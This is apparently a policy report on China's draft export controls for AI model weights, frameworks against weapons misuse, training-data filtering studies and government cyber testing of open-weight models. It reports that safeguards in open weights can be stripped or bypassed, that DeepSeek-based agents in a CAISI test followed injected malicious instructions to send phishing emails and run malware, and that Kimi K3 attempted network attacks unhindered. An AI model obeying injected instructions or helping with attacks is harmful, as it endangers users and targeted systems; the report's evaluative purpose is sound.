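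The exceptions in the draft show that the newspaper's reading is wrong. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that models trained on important data have two exceptions of their own. One applies if the developer could lawfully obtain the data from public sources. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets three conditions: the data have not substantially improved research and development in the core technology of the relevant field, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. The firm warns that a model covered by one of these exceptions may still need a licence under the entry for core technology. That warning would make no sense if important data and core technology were a single test.

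Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists models trained on important data alongside models that meet the technical thresholds. A model trained on important data can therefore need a licence however little compute its developer used.

This could affect much smaller models than Kimi K3. Suppose a Chinese research institute fine-tunes a 30-billion-parameter model on detailed records of the national power grid and wants to publish the result. The model has less than a fiftieth of the parameters needed to meet the size test, but if the records are important data, the institute would probably need a licence, even though the records themselves stayed in China.

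The 0.1% allowance is generous for large general models. If officials measure the share in tokens, a developer that trained on 40 trillion tokens could include 40 billion tokens of important data, although it would still have to meet the three conditions. Officials would also have to rely heavily on the developer's own records, because nobody can extract a list of the training data from the weights.

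### One model, four ways abroad

The hypothetical model used earlier to compare compute thresholds has two trillion parameters, just enough to meet the size test. If its developer were Chinese and had trained it without core or important data, the need for a licence would depend on how foreigners get to use the model, because the ministry is mainly concerned with whether restricted technology moves out of China.

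| Route | Does the model leave China? | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use an API, with the model on servers in China | No | Outside the controls |
| A foreign company receives the weights under a commercial licence | Yes | Export licence required |
| The developer runs the model on its own servers abroad | Yes | Automatic licence available |
| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | Yes | Automatic licence promised |

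Customers who use a model through an API (a programming interface) never hold the model itself. The ministry treats API access, apps, websites and online software in the same way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that this treatment covers only the service. If the developer also sends a customer its restricted source code to help with a technical problem, it may need a licence for the code.

The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device from the controls. This is harder to reconcile with its main question, because the weights do end up on a phone or laptop abroad. The reason may be that a compressed model normally exposes less than the full one, but the ministry hasn't said how small or limited a model must be to qualify.

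A commercial licence for model weights is the clearest case of an export, because it lets the customer run the model and Chinese law counts permission to use a technology as a transfer. This applies even if the developer keeps all the intellectual property and forbids the customer to pass the model on. China's existing regulations on technology trade make the process slow, because an exporter of restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before starting substantive negotiations, then apply for an export licence after signing a contract.

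If a developer hosted a model on its own servers in Singapore, no other company would be involved, but the weights would still leave China, so the ministry counts this as an export. It offers automatic licensing for such exports because it considers the risk easier to control. Its example is the developer's own cloud, and it doesn't say whether rented servers also qualify. This matters because Chinese companies also sell through foreign clouds, as Z.AI does on Amazon Web Services. If Amazon received the weights of a new closed model to host it, the arrangement would look more like a commercial licence.

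### Weights that are already public, and first releases

The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so the draft controls do not cover weights that are already published. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 three months before the announcement, so K3 is exempt even though it easily meets the size test. Foreign users can keep the copies they have and download new ones. This is the only realistic rule, since China cannot recall those copies.

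The exclusion probably doesn't cover everything used to make a published model. Developers of open-weight models usually don't publish their training code and data, and the draft lists source code separately from weights, so Moonshot could still need a licence to sell K3's unpublished training code to a foreign company.

Uploading a new model of K3's size would be the export, because the model would not be public until then. The ministry says it will apply automatic licensing and other measures to open-source AI so that companies can in most cases export as soon as they report. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* translates this as letting exports proceed "upon registration".

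China already has automatic licences for trade in goods. Officials use them to monitor imports and exports and must grant them to anyone who applies properly. If the ministries take the same approach to weights, a developer would have to fill in a form before each large release and could then go ahead. But they have not published the procedure, so developers don't know how long it will take, what they must submit, or whether an official can refuse. The ministry has not defined "open-source" for this purpose either. It probably means to include ordinary open-weight releases, since Chinese official texts often use the word that way, but models released under licences with many restrictions could be a harder case. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to treat the promised measures as exemptions that already apply.

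Automatic licensing also would not obviously help a model covered by a prohibition. A developer that had trained a model on core data would presumably have to keep the weights in China, even if it wanted to release them openly.

Chinese developers can currently publish model weights without a licence. Under the draft, the ministries would hear about each covered release beforehand, even if officials granted every licence. The ministries could later require a safety evaluation for a licence, or slow down a particular application, without setting up a new system. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it could.

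The size test mostly determines how many releases this would affect. Four Chinese models already met it in October by ChinaTalk's count, while no released Chinese model was known to meet the compute test. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the final catalogue takes effect, because weights that are public by then should stay outside the controls. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, so it could raise the thresholds as models grow.

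### What developers did next

In the weeks after the announcement, Chinese companies became more careful about what they released. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson describe the new models as weaker at attacking systems but better at defending them.

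The draft gives Alibaba a reason to keep its weights private. Hosted models of any size are outside the controls, while publishing a model above two trillion parameters would mean applying for a licence under rules that don't exist yet. But Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private in 2025, long before the draft, and it earns money when customers run models on its cloud, so it may well have made the same decision without Announcement 48. The ministry also promises open releases an easier licence than commercial ones, which would be strange if it had wanted to discourage open release.

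The changes to cyber capabilities match the draft more closely. A large model may get an automatic licence, but a prohibited technology cannot get one, so developers have reason to remove abilities that might bring a model under the ban. It is unclear how much they would need to remove. The bans partly concern attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and may not cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking. Technology for finding vulnerabilities, which is useful for both attack and defence, is listed as needing only a licence.

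There were other reasons for caution that autumn. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a November event that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would be capable of real harm. American developers had been restricting their most capable cyber models for months. Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about vulnerabilities.

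The August date doesn't entirely rule out government influence. Z.ai had been at the summer meetings, and the ministry says it listened to the main companies before it published the draft. The companies may have known roughly what was coming and prepared for it. If so, the announcement can't have caused everything that followed it, and developers were more likely responding to growing official concern and to the attacks themselves. The draft probably had most influence on the timing and on which abilities they removed first.

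So far, the practical effect on foreign users is uncertainty about future models. Shivam notes that Indian businesses build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. These businesses can keep running the models they have downloaded, but a company that planned to switch to a better free model every year now has to consider that the next one may arrive late or only as a paid service.

### Openness and control in Xi's July speech

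In his Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and guarding against loss of control. He didn't explain which should take priority when a developer is about to publish a very capable model. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

The draft supports Webster's reading. The ministry says the AI entries are mainly meant to keep the technology safe and controllable and to encourage open source, and it doesn't rank these aims. The ministry also has a diplomatic reason to keep models available. It promises members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body promoted by China, further help with the technology exports they need for joint projects and training. That promise would be less useful to countries that rely on free Chinese models if the best ones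 were no longer released.

The draft exempts weights that are already published, and new ones should be approved almost automatically, so it can be read as favouring openness. If the ministries expect to approve every open release, the licence does little to prevent loss of control, since a dangerous model would be approved as quickly as a harmless one. To refuse any, they would need a way to tell which models are too dangerous to publish, and the draft's tests of size, compute and rank don't show this.

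## Rules against weapons misuse, and what still works after weights are public

Several frameworks address weapons misuse directly, unlike the licensing tests in China's draft export rules. These frameworks describe much the same danger but differ widely in what developers should do about it, and only some safeguards still work after a model's weights are public.

### How each framework describes the danger

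Sheehan and Singer quote Framework 2.0 as listing "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Loss of control here means dangerous knowledge spreading to people who shouldn't have it, not an AI system escaping human direction. The list includes missiles but omits radiological weapons, which are usually included in CBRN.

Models could spread weapons knowledge in two ways. Jiang quotes the framework's explanation that developers often train models on broad datasets, which may include the basics of weapons science, and that some systems also have retrieval tools. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model can use facts it never learned in training. The drafters fear that extremists or terrorists could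 acquire know-how in these ways, and even make and use such weapons.

To address the first problem, the framework tells developers to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training, as version 1.0 already did in 2024. It names the fields but doesn't specify which data within them is sensitive, so a developer has to decide which biology papers to exclude. A technical standard could settle that. China's market regulator and standards administration issued a draft standard on training data, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), in April 2024 and finalised it a year later. The draft predates version 1.0 of the framework, so it probably wasn't written to implement the weapons instruction.

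China's central government has been more selective about which weapons it links to AI. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that a November 2025 white paper on arms control called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" but didn't mention AI risks in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues. The newsletter suggests that the government may have included the chemical risks simply to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety it had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

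According to CSET, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code's descriptions of CBRN threats and cyber offence both cover inexperienced people who could now attempt an attack and capable groups that could do more damage.

The assessment starts well before release. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories write out scenarios for each risk, define tiers of severity and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. That estimate should be particularly useful to developers planning an open release, because developers have to choose the training data long before they can test the finished model.

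California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's original bill set the casualty threshold at 100. SB 53 also requires the model to contribute in one of several listed ways, which include giving expert-level assistance with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker directed an open-weight model step by step might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did, but the EU's cyber category would include it.

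South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its compute threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, but it does not list any weapons.

| Framework | Weapons risk | Main duty | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Framework 2.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge, including through retrieval | Exclude sensitive data from training | No penalty of its own |
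| EU: Code of Practice | CBRN threats and cyber offence | Assess both and reduce them to an acceptable level before release | The provider must show compliance with the AI Act another way, and the Commission can fine it under the Act |
| California: SB 53 | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | For large developers, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
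| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Civil penalties |

Framework 2.0 has the least legal force of the four, but it is the only one that tells developers to use a particular safeguard against weapons misuse. The EU Code mentions filtering training data as one of several options developers can choose from. California's law requires developers to explain their safeguards without prescribing any.

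### Which safeguards survive release

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | On the company's servers | Lost, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
| Identity checks, usage logs and account bans | On the company's servers | Lost for anyone who runs their own copy |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Present in every copy, but weak |
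| Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics | In the weights | Useful against clever questions, weak against further training |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | In the weights, as an absence | Survives best, but the user can supply the missing text |

A downloaded open-weight model keeps its refusals, but people can remove them, usually with little loss of the model's ability, and some already share altered copies. Refusals still deter casual users, but a government shouldn't count on them to stop a determined one.

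Safeguards can be unreliable even in unmodified models. In 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the models rejected fewer than 40% of harmful requests that used advanced prompting tricks. When testers asked them to rewrite code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

The weakness of refusals and circuit breaking is that they usually leave the knowledge in the model. Developers add both after the model has learned about pathogens, and they mostly affect whether that knowledge comes out. The Chinese instruction to exclude such data from training is more promising because the model never learns the material.

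### Testing the instruction to exclude data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best public test of this idea. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and others on the same data after removing text about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

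The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". About 92% had fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. A small language model could then read the rest and separate worrying documents from ordinary biology. The second stage used less than 1% as much compute as training the main model.

The researchers erred on the side of removing too much. In the main phase of training, both versions of the filtered data left out everything the blocklist had caught, about 8.4% of all documents. In a shorter final phase, the researchers used the filter's second stage to put harmless documents back into only one version.

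To measure dangerous knowledge without handling truly dangerous material, the team used a public set of questions about related but harmless biology. The original questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

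They then trained the finished models on the missing subject to see how quickly the knowledge would return. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering also held up well under harmless changes. Further training on encyclopaedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but it didn't restore any of the knowledge that the filter had kept out. This matters for open release because most people who modify models mean no harm, and a safeguard is of little use if they can destroy it by accident.

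In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is still not a lot. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can train a model could easily afford to continue for longer. They think the main obstacle would be finding good training material. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 producing the documents and questions used in the experiments, and the team expects genuinely dangerous material to be harder to put together, though it says it doesn't know how much harder. A hostile state, or a group with its own microbiologists, would probably have less trouble than a lone extremist.

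The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of their test of ordinary biology because those subjects overlapped with the filtered material, so the results don't show the loss to legitimate virologists. A hospital laboratory running a free, filtered model on its own computers might find that it lacks the knowledge the laboratory needs. The European Commission's Code encourages developers to find targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical abilities. That will be difficult when the same research is useful to both vaccine researchers and bioterrorists.

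An advantage of missing knowledge is that outsiders can check for it. An official can download the model and ask it questions. The questions would need careful design, as the problem with the longest answers shows, and the official might mistake a refusal for missing knowledge. Even so, testing the model would be easier than verifying a company's account of what it removed from trillions of tokens.

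### When the user supplies the missing text

The same experiments showed the main limit of filtering, which is that filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. The team prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models had learned little about the subject, but they did well when given the abstract.

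This is the retrieval problem that Framework 2.0 describes, and excluding data from training doesn't solve it. A company that serves a model can decide which documents its retrieval tool may search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could open a database of sensitive research only to trusted users, so that a filtered model would be more useful to biologists than to strangers. This is a good arrangement for a closed model, but someone who runs a downloaded model can connect it to any documents they have.

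How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. The team points out that when dangerous information is easy to find, a person can read it without a model, so the model may add little. That seems right when a single abstract answers the question. It is less reassuring when someone has collected 50 papers and understands half of each. A strong reasoning model could explain the terms, identify where two papers disagree and work out which one applies, even if it hadn't learned the subject in training. The experiment didn't test this kind of help, and its models were too weak to give much of it.

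Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the supplied abstracts, so each safeguard protects against some attacks that the other misses. But no combination resisted someone who both trained the model further and gave it the relevant text. The team also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, on the theory that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This didn't improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores.

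### Filtering in larger models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small by current standards. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. The formula for training compute gives about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for each, which is below even the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model. Larger models are better at piecing together facts from scattered hints, so a filter that works at 6.9 billion parameters might leave gaps that a much larger model could fill.

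The evidence from bigger models is mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been cut this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not.

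This doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI only reduced the biology text, while the earlier team tried to remove all of the relevant part. If 1,000 documents contain the same fact, a model can probably still learn it from 500. The comparison is also less controlled, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways. But it suggests that a developer could follow the Chinese instruction in good faith, remove a lot of text and end up with a model that knows nearly as much as before. A standard would catch this if it were based on what the model can answer rather than on how much text the developer removed.

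Later research is more encouraging about filtering in larger models. In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported experiments that used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of related subjects. Filtering had a greater effect in larger models, and the largest performed on medical text as if they had been trained with about 7,000 times less compute. These models were still far smaller than the best open-weight ones, and nobody has published a test of thorough filtering in a model close to the size of Kimi K3.

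Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing cyber offence. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and much less well for general tendencies. They think this explains why other researchers got disappointing results from filtering out toxic text. Skill at attacking computers depends heavily on ordinary programming, which is common throughout the training data, and defenders need most of the same knowledge. Removing it all would make a model bad at coding. Framework 2.0's instruction gives nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles as its examples, and it probably can't usefully extend much further. For cyber risks, governments have to rely more on measuring what a model can do.

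### Assessing the worst case before release

Developers of open-weight models used to report mainly how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are little evidence of what a model could do after someone modified it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI instead tested versions it had made as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For these tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not train a similar model from scratch.

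OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the assessment. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability under the company's safety policy. For biology, High means the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general, which is a version of the marginal-risk test.

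OpenAI answered no to both questions. The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. It was also much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run further tests, in which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model hadn't reached High, and the company published the weights.

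OpenAI modified its own model for these tests but not the competing open models. An attacker could improve those too, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which is an error on the cautious side. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results, while its product launch depended on the result. The assessment also had to rely on written tests of biological knowledge, and doing well on those does not show an ability to make something in a laboratory.

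The result will also become outdated, because by 2030 people will have better methods for improving the same gpt-oss weights and better tools to connect the model to. An assessment of a closed model can be less exact, because the company can repeat it every few months and add safeguards if the result changes. An open release needs a safety margin for future improvements, and OpenAI's study doesn't estimate how large that margin should be.

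Even so, this is the most useful published example of what a framework could require. An assessor tests the most dangerous version of the model that a realistic attacker could make, and compares it with both a fixed threshold and the open models already available. Without the fixed threshold, the assessment would miss small increases in risk that add up, as the marginal-risk test does. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this kind of assessment, because its signatories have to match the efforts of realistic attackers when they evaluate a model. In California, a large developer has to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment, but it could comply by testing only the released version of its model. Framework 2.0 addresses a different problem, calling for stronger assessment of flaws that spread from open-source models.

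Few developers could fully replicate OpenAI's study, which used the company's best training methods, specialist data and a lot of computing power. A half-hearted attempt by a university or start-up could miss dangers and lead it to conclude that its model was safe. Models from small developers are usually weaker, so this may not matter much at first. If a small developer's model is capable, a government institute or an independent laboratory would be a better assessor.

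### Whether models help people in the laboratory

A high score on a virology test doesn't prove that a model can help someone with no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes the largest public randomised trial of that question. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory, resembling the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to use AI models and gave the others only the internet. They registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group.

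Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is too small to mean anything. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

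The trial is good evidence against the claim that a chatbot could turn anyone into a virologist in 2025. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate, the trial could easily have missed it.

The trial's models are also out of date. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, they had caught up with the trial's models by the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3 came close to that year's frontier. People have also become better at using AI. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, which is a serious gap because many arguments about open release depend on what such a trial would find.

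Developers' publications since then suggest more help for people who already have skills and money. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Because this is a developer's assessment of its own closed model, it deserves less confidence than a randomised trial. Anthropic also argues publicly for stricter testing of open models, although it had a commercial reason to play down the danger of its own product.

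The two findings are compatible. A novice's main difficulty may be keeping cells alive or noticing contamination, which a model can describe but not do. A trained team can already do those things and may need help only with a design problem or an experiment that keeps failing, where a model's knowledge is more useful. Mythos 5 was also about a year newer than the models in the trial.

Leaving weapons knowledge out of the training data should work best against novices, who don't know which papers to look for and couldn't assemble a good training set. A well-resourced team could find the papers and build the training set itself. Framework 2.0's instruction on training data therefore offers some protection against a lone extremist but little against an organised group with its own scientists. If a worst-case assessment finds that an open-weight model would give such a group substantial help,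 no safeguard tested so far would reliably prevent this after release, and the developer would have to keep the weights private.

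## Government testing of open-weight models

OpenAI judged its own worst-case tests of gpt-oss. A government institute would be more independent. It can test a model before release if the developer agrees, or download the weights once they are public. The United States has set up a scheme for testing before release, but it reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

### The June 2026 executive order

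On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for publishing a model.

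The 30 days therefore end before the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before its public launch. This suits closed models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences first. An open-weight release may have no such stage, because uploading the weights gives everyone the model at once. Still, the order neither mentions nor excludes open-weight models.

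The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, whether its weights were open or closed.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of an earlier draft. Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

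### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed to CBS News in early August that the administration had finalised the testing framework, but gave no details. Officials previewed it to AI companies on 4 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published it, so nearly everything known about its contents comes from unnamed sources.

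According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, and a provision explicitly bars interpreting the framework as a restriction on them after release. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it.

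News outlets describe the exemption differently. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, says officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested. Xinhua, citing American media, reports that the framework exempts American open-weight models and covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an exemption for open models in general. These accounts are compatible, since a framework that covers only closed models would exempt open ones from both countries. But nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed can check this without the framework's text.

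The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

Developers can't tell from public information when a model has reached that level. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, especially for developers of open models, who would need to know whether to ask for a review before uploading anything.

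### Why the framework leaves out open models

The administration wants American open models to succeed. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that such models have a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and become outdated almost immediately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed AI companies dominating the market than of Chinese competition.

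A voluntary testing scheme works on companies that want good relations with the US government, but the government has no such hold over Moonshot or Alibaba. It has considered other measures against Chinese models, such as letting American companies host them only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Such a rule would control how Americans use a model but provide no information about what the model can do.

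But the government's lack of power over Moonshot doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American developers such as Nvidia and OpenAI, which could volunteer their open models as easily as their closed ones. Until its weights are released, an open-weight model is as private as any other, so the government could test it in the same way.

Test results would also matter more for an open model because, as PYMNTS points out, a powerful one is difficult to recall after release. Testing could help even if the developer went ahead with the release. The June order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. With 30 days' access to an open model, the clearinghouse could look for flaws that attackers would soon be able to find with the same model.

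The best argument for the exemption is that closed models have so far been better at hacking, so testing them gives some warning of what open models may do later. These tests can reasonably substitute for testing open models only if the time open models take to catch up is fairly predictable.

### Changes since October 2026

Most of the changes since October concern the testers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had published the government's evaluations of Chinese models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by 8 November the centre had no permanent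 leader and had stopped publishing research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Critics told AP they feared officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. Either way, losing the published results matters especially for open-weight models, because the companies that host them and the organisations that attackers might target with them need to see the results themselves.

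The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a new task force has 120 days to advise Trump on AI risks, including standards for advanced models, so its advice should arrive in early 2027.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The existing scheme was still voluntary when MeriTalk reported on the bill in mid-November.

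### What governments found in Chinese models

A government that tests published weights doesn't need the developer's consent. It can also run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't see the test questions or change the model during testing. But the results come too late to affect the release.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published at the end of September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions could divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. The jailbreak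 figures that the Manhattan Institute cites come from the same evaluation.

By then, R1 had been public for eight months. A former State Department official writes in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders held up the results for months.

CAISI was faster with GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days later and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

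Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested the hosted version and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were due.

One of the two main tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 never achieved it, while the strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

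The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt begins with access to the network and has a limit of 100 million tokens. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks.

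UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. They call their results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way through.

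The assessment shows that testers can learn something useful in a week, but it did not legally bind Moonshot. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Governments could test K3 early only because Moonshot happened to offer a hosted version first. The EU's Code of Practice only suggests a period of hosted access before the weights are published. Requiring one would give testers this opportunity every time.

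### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well as each open one, then counted the months between their release dates.

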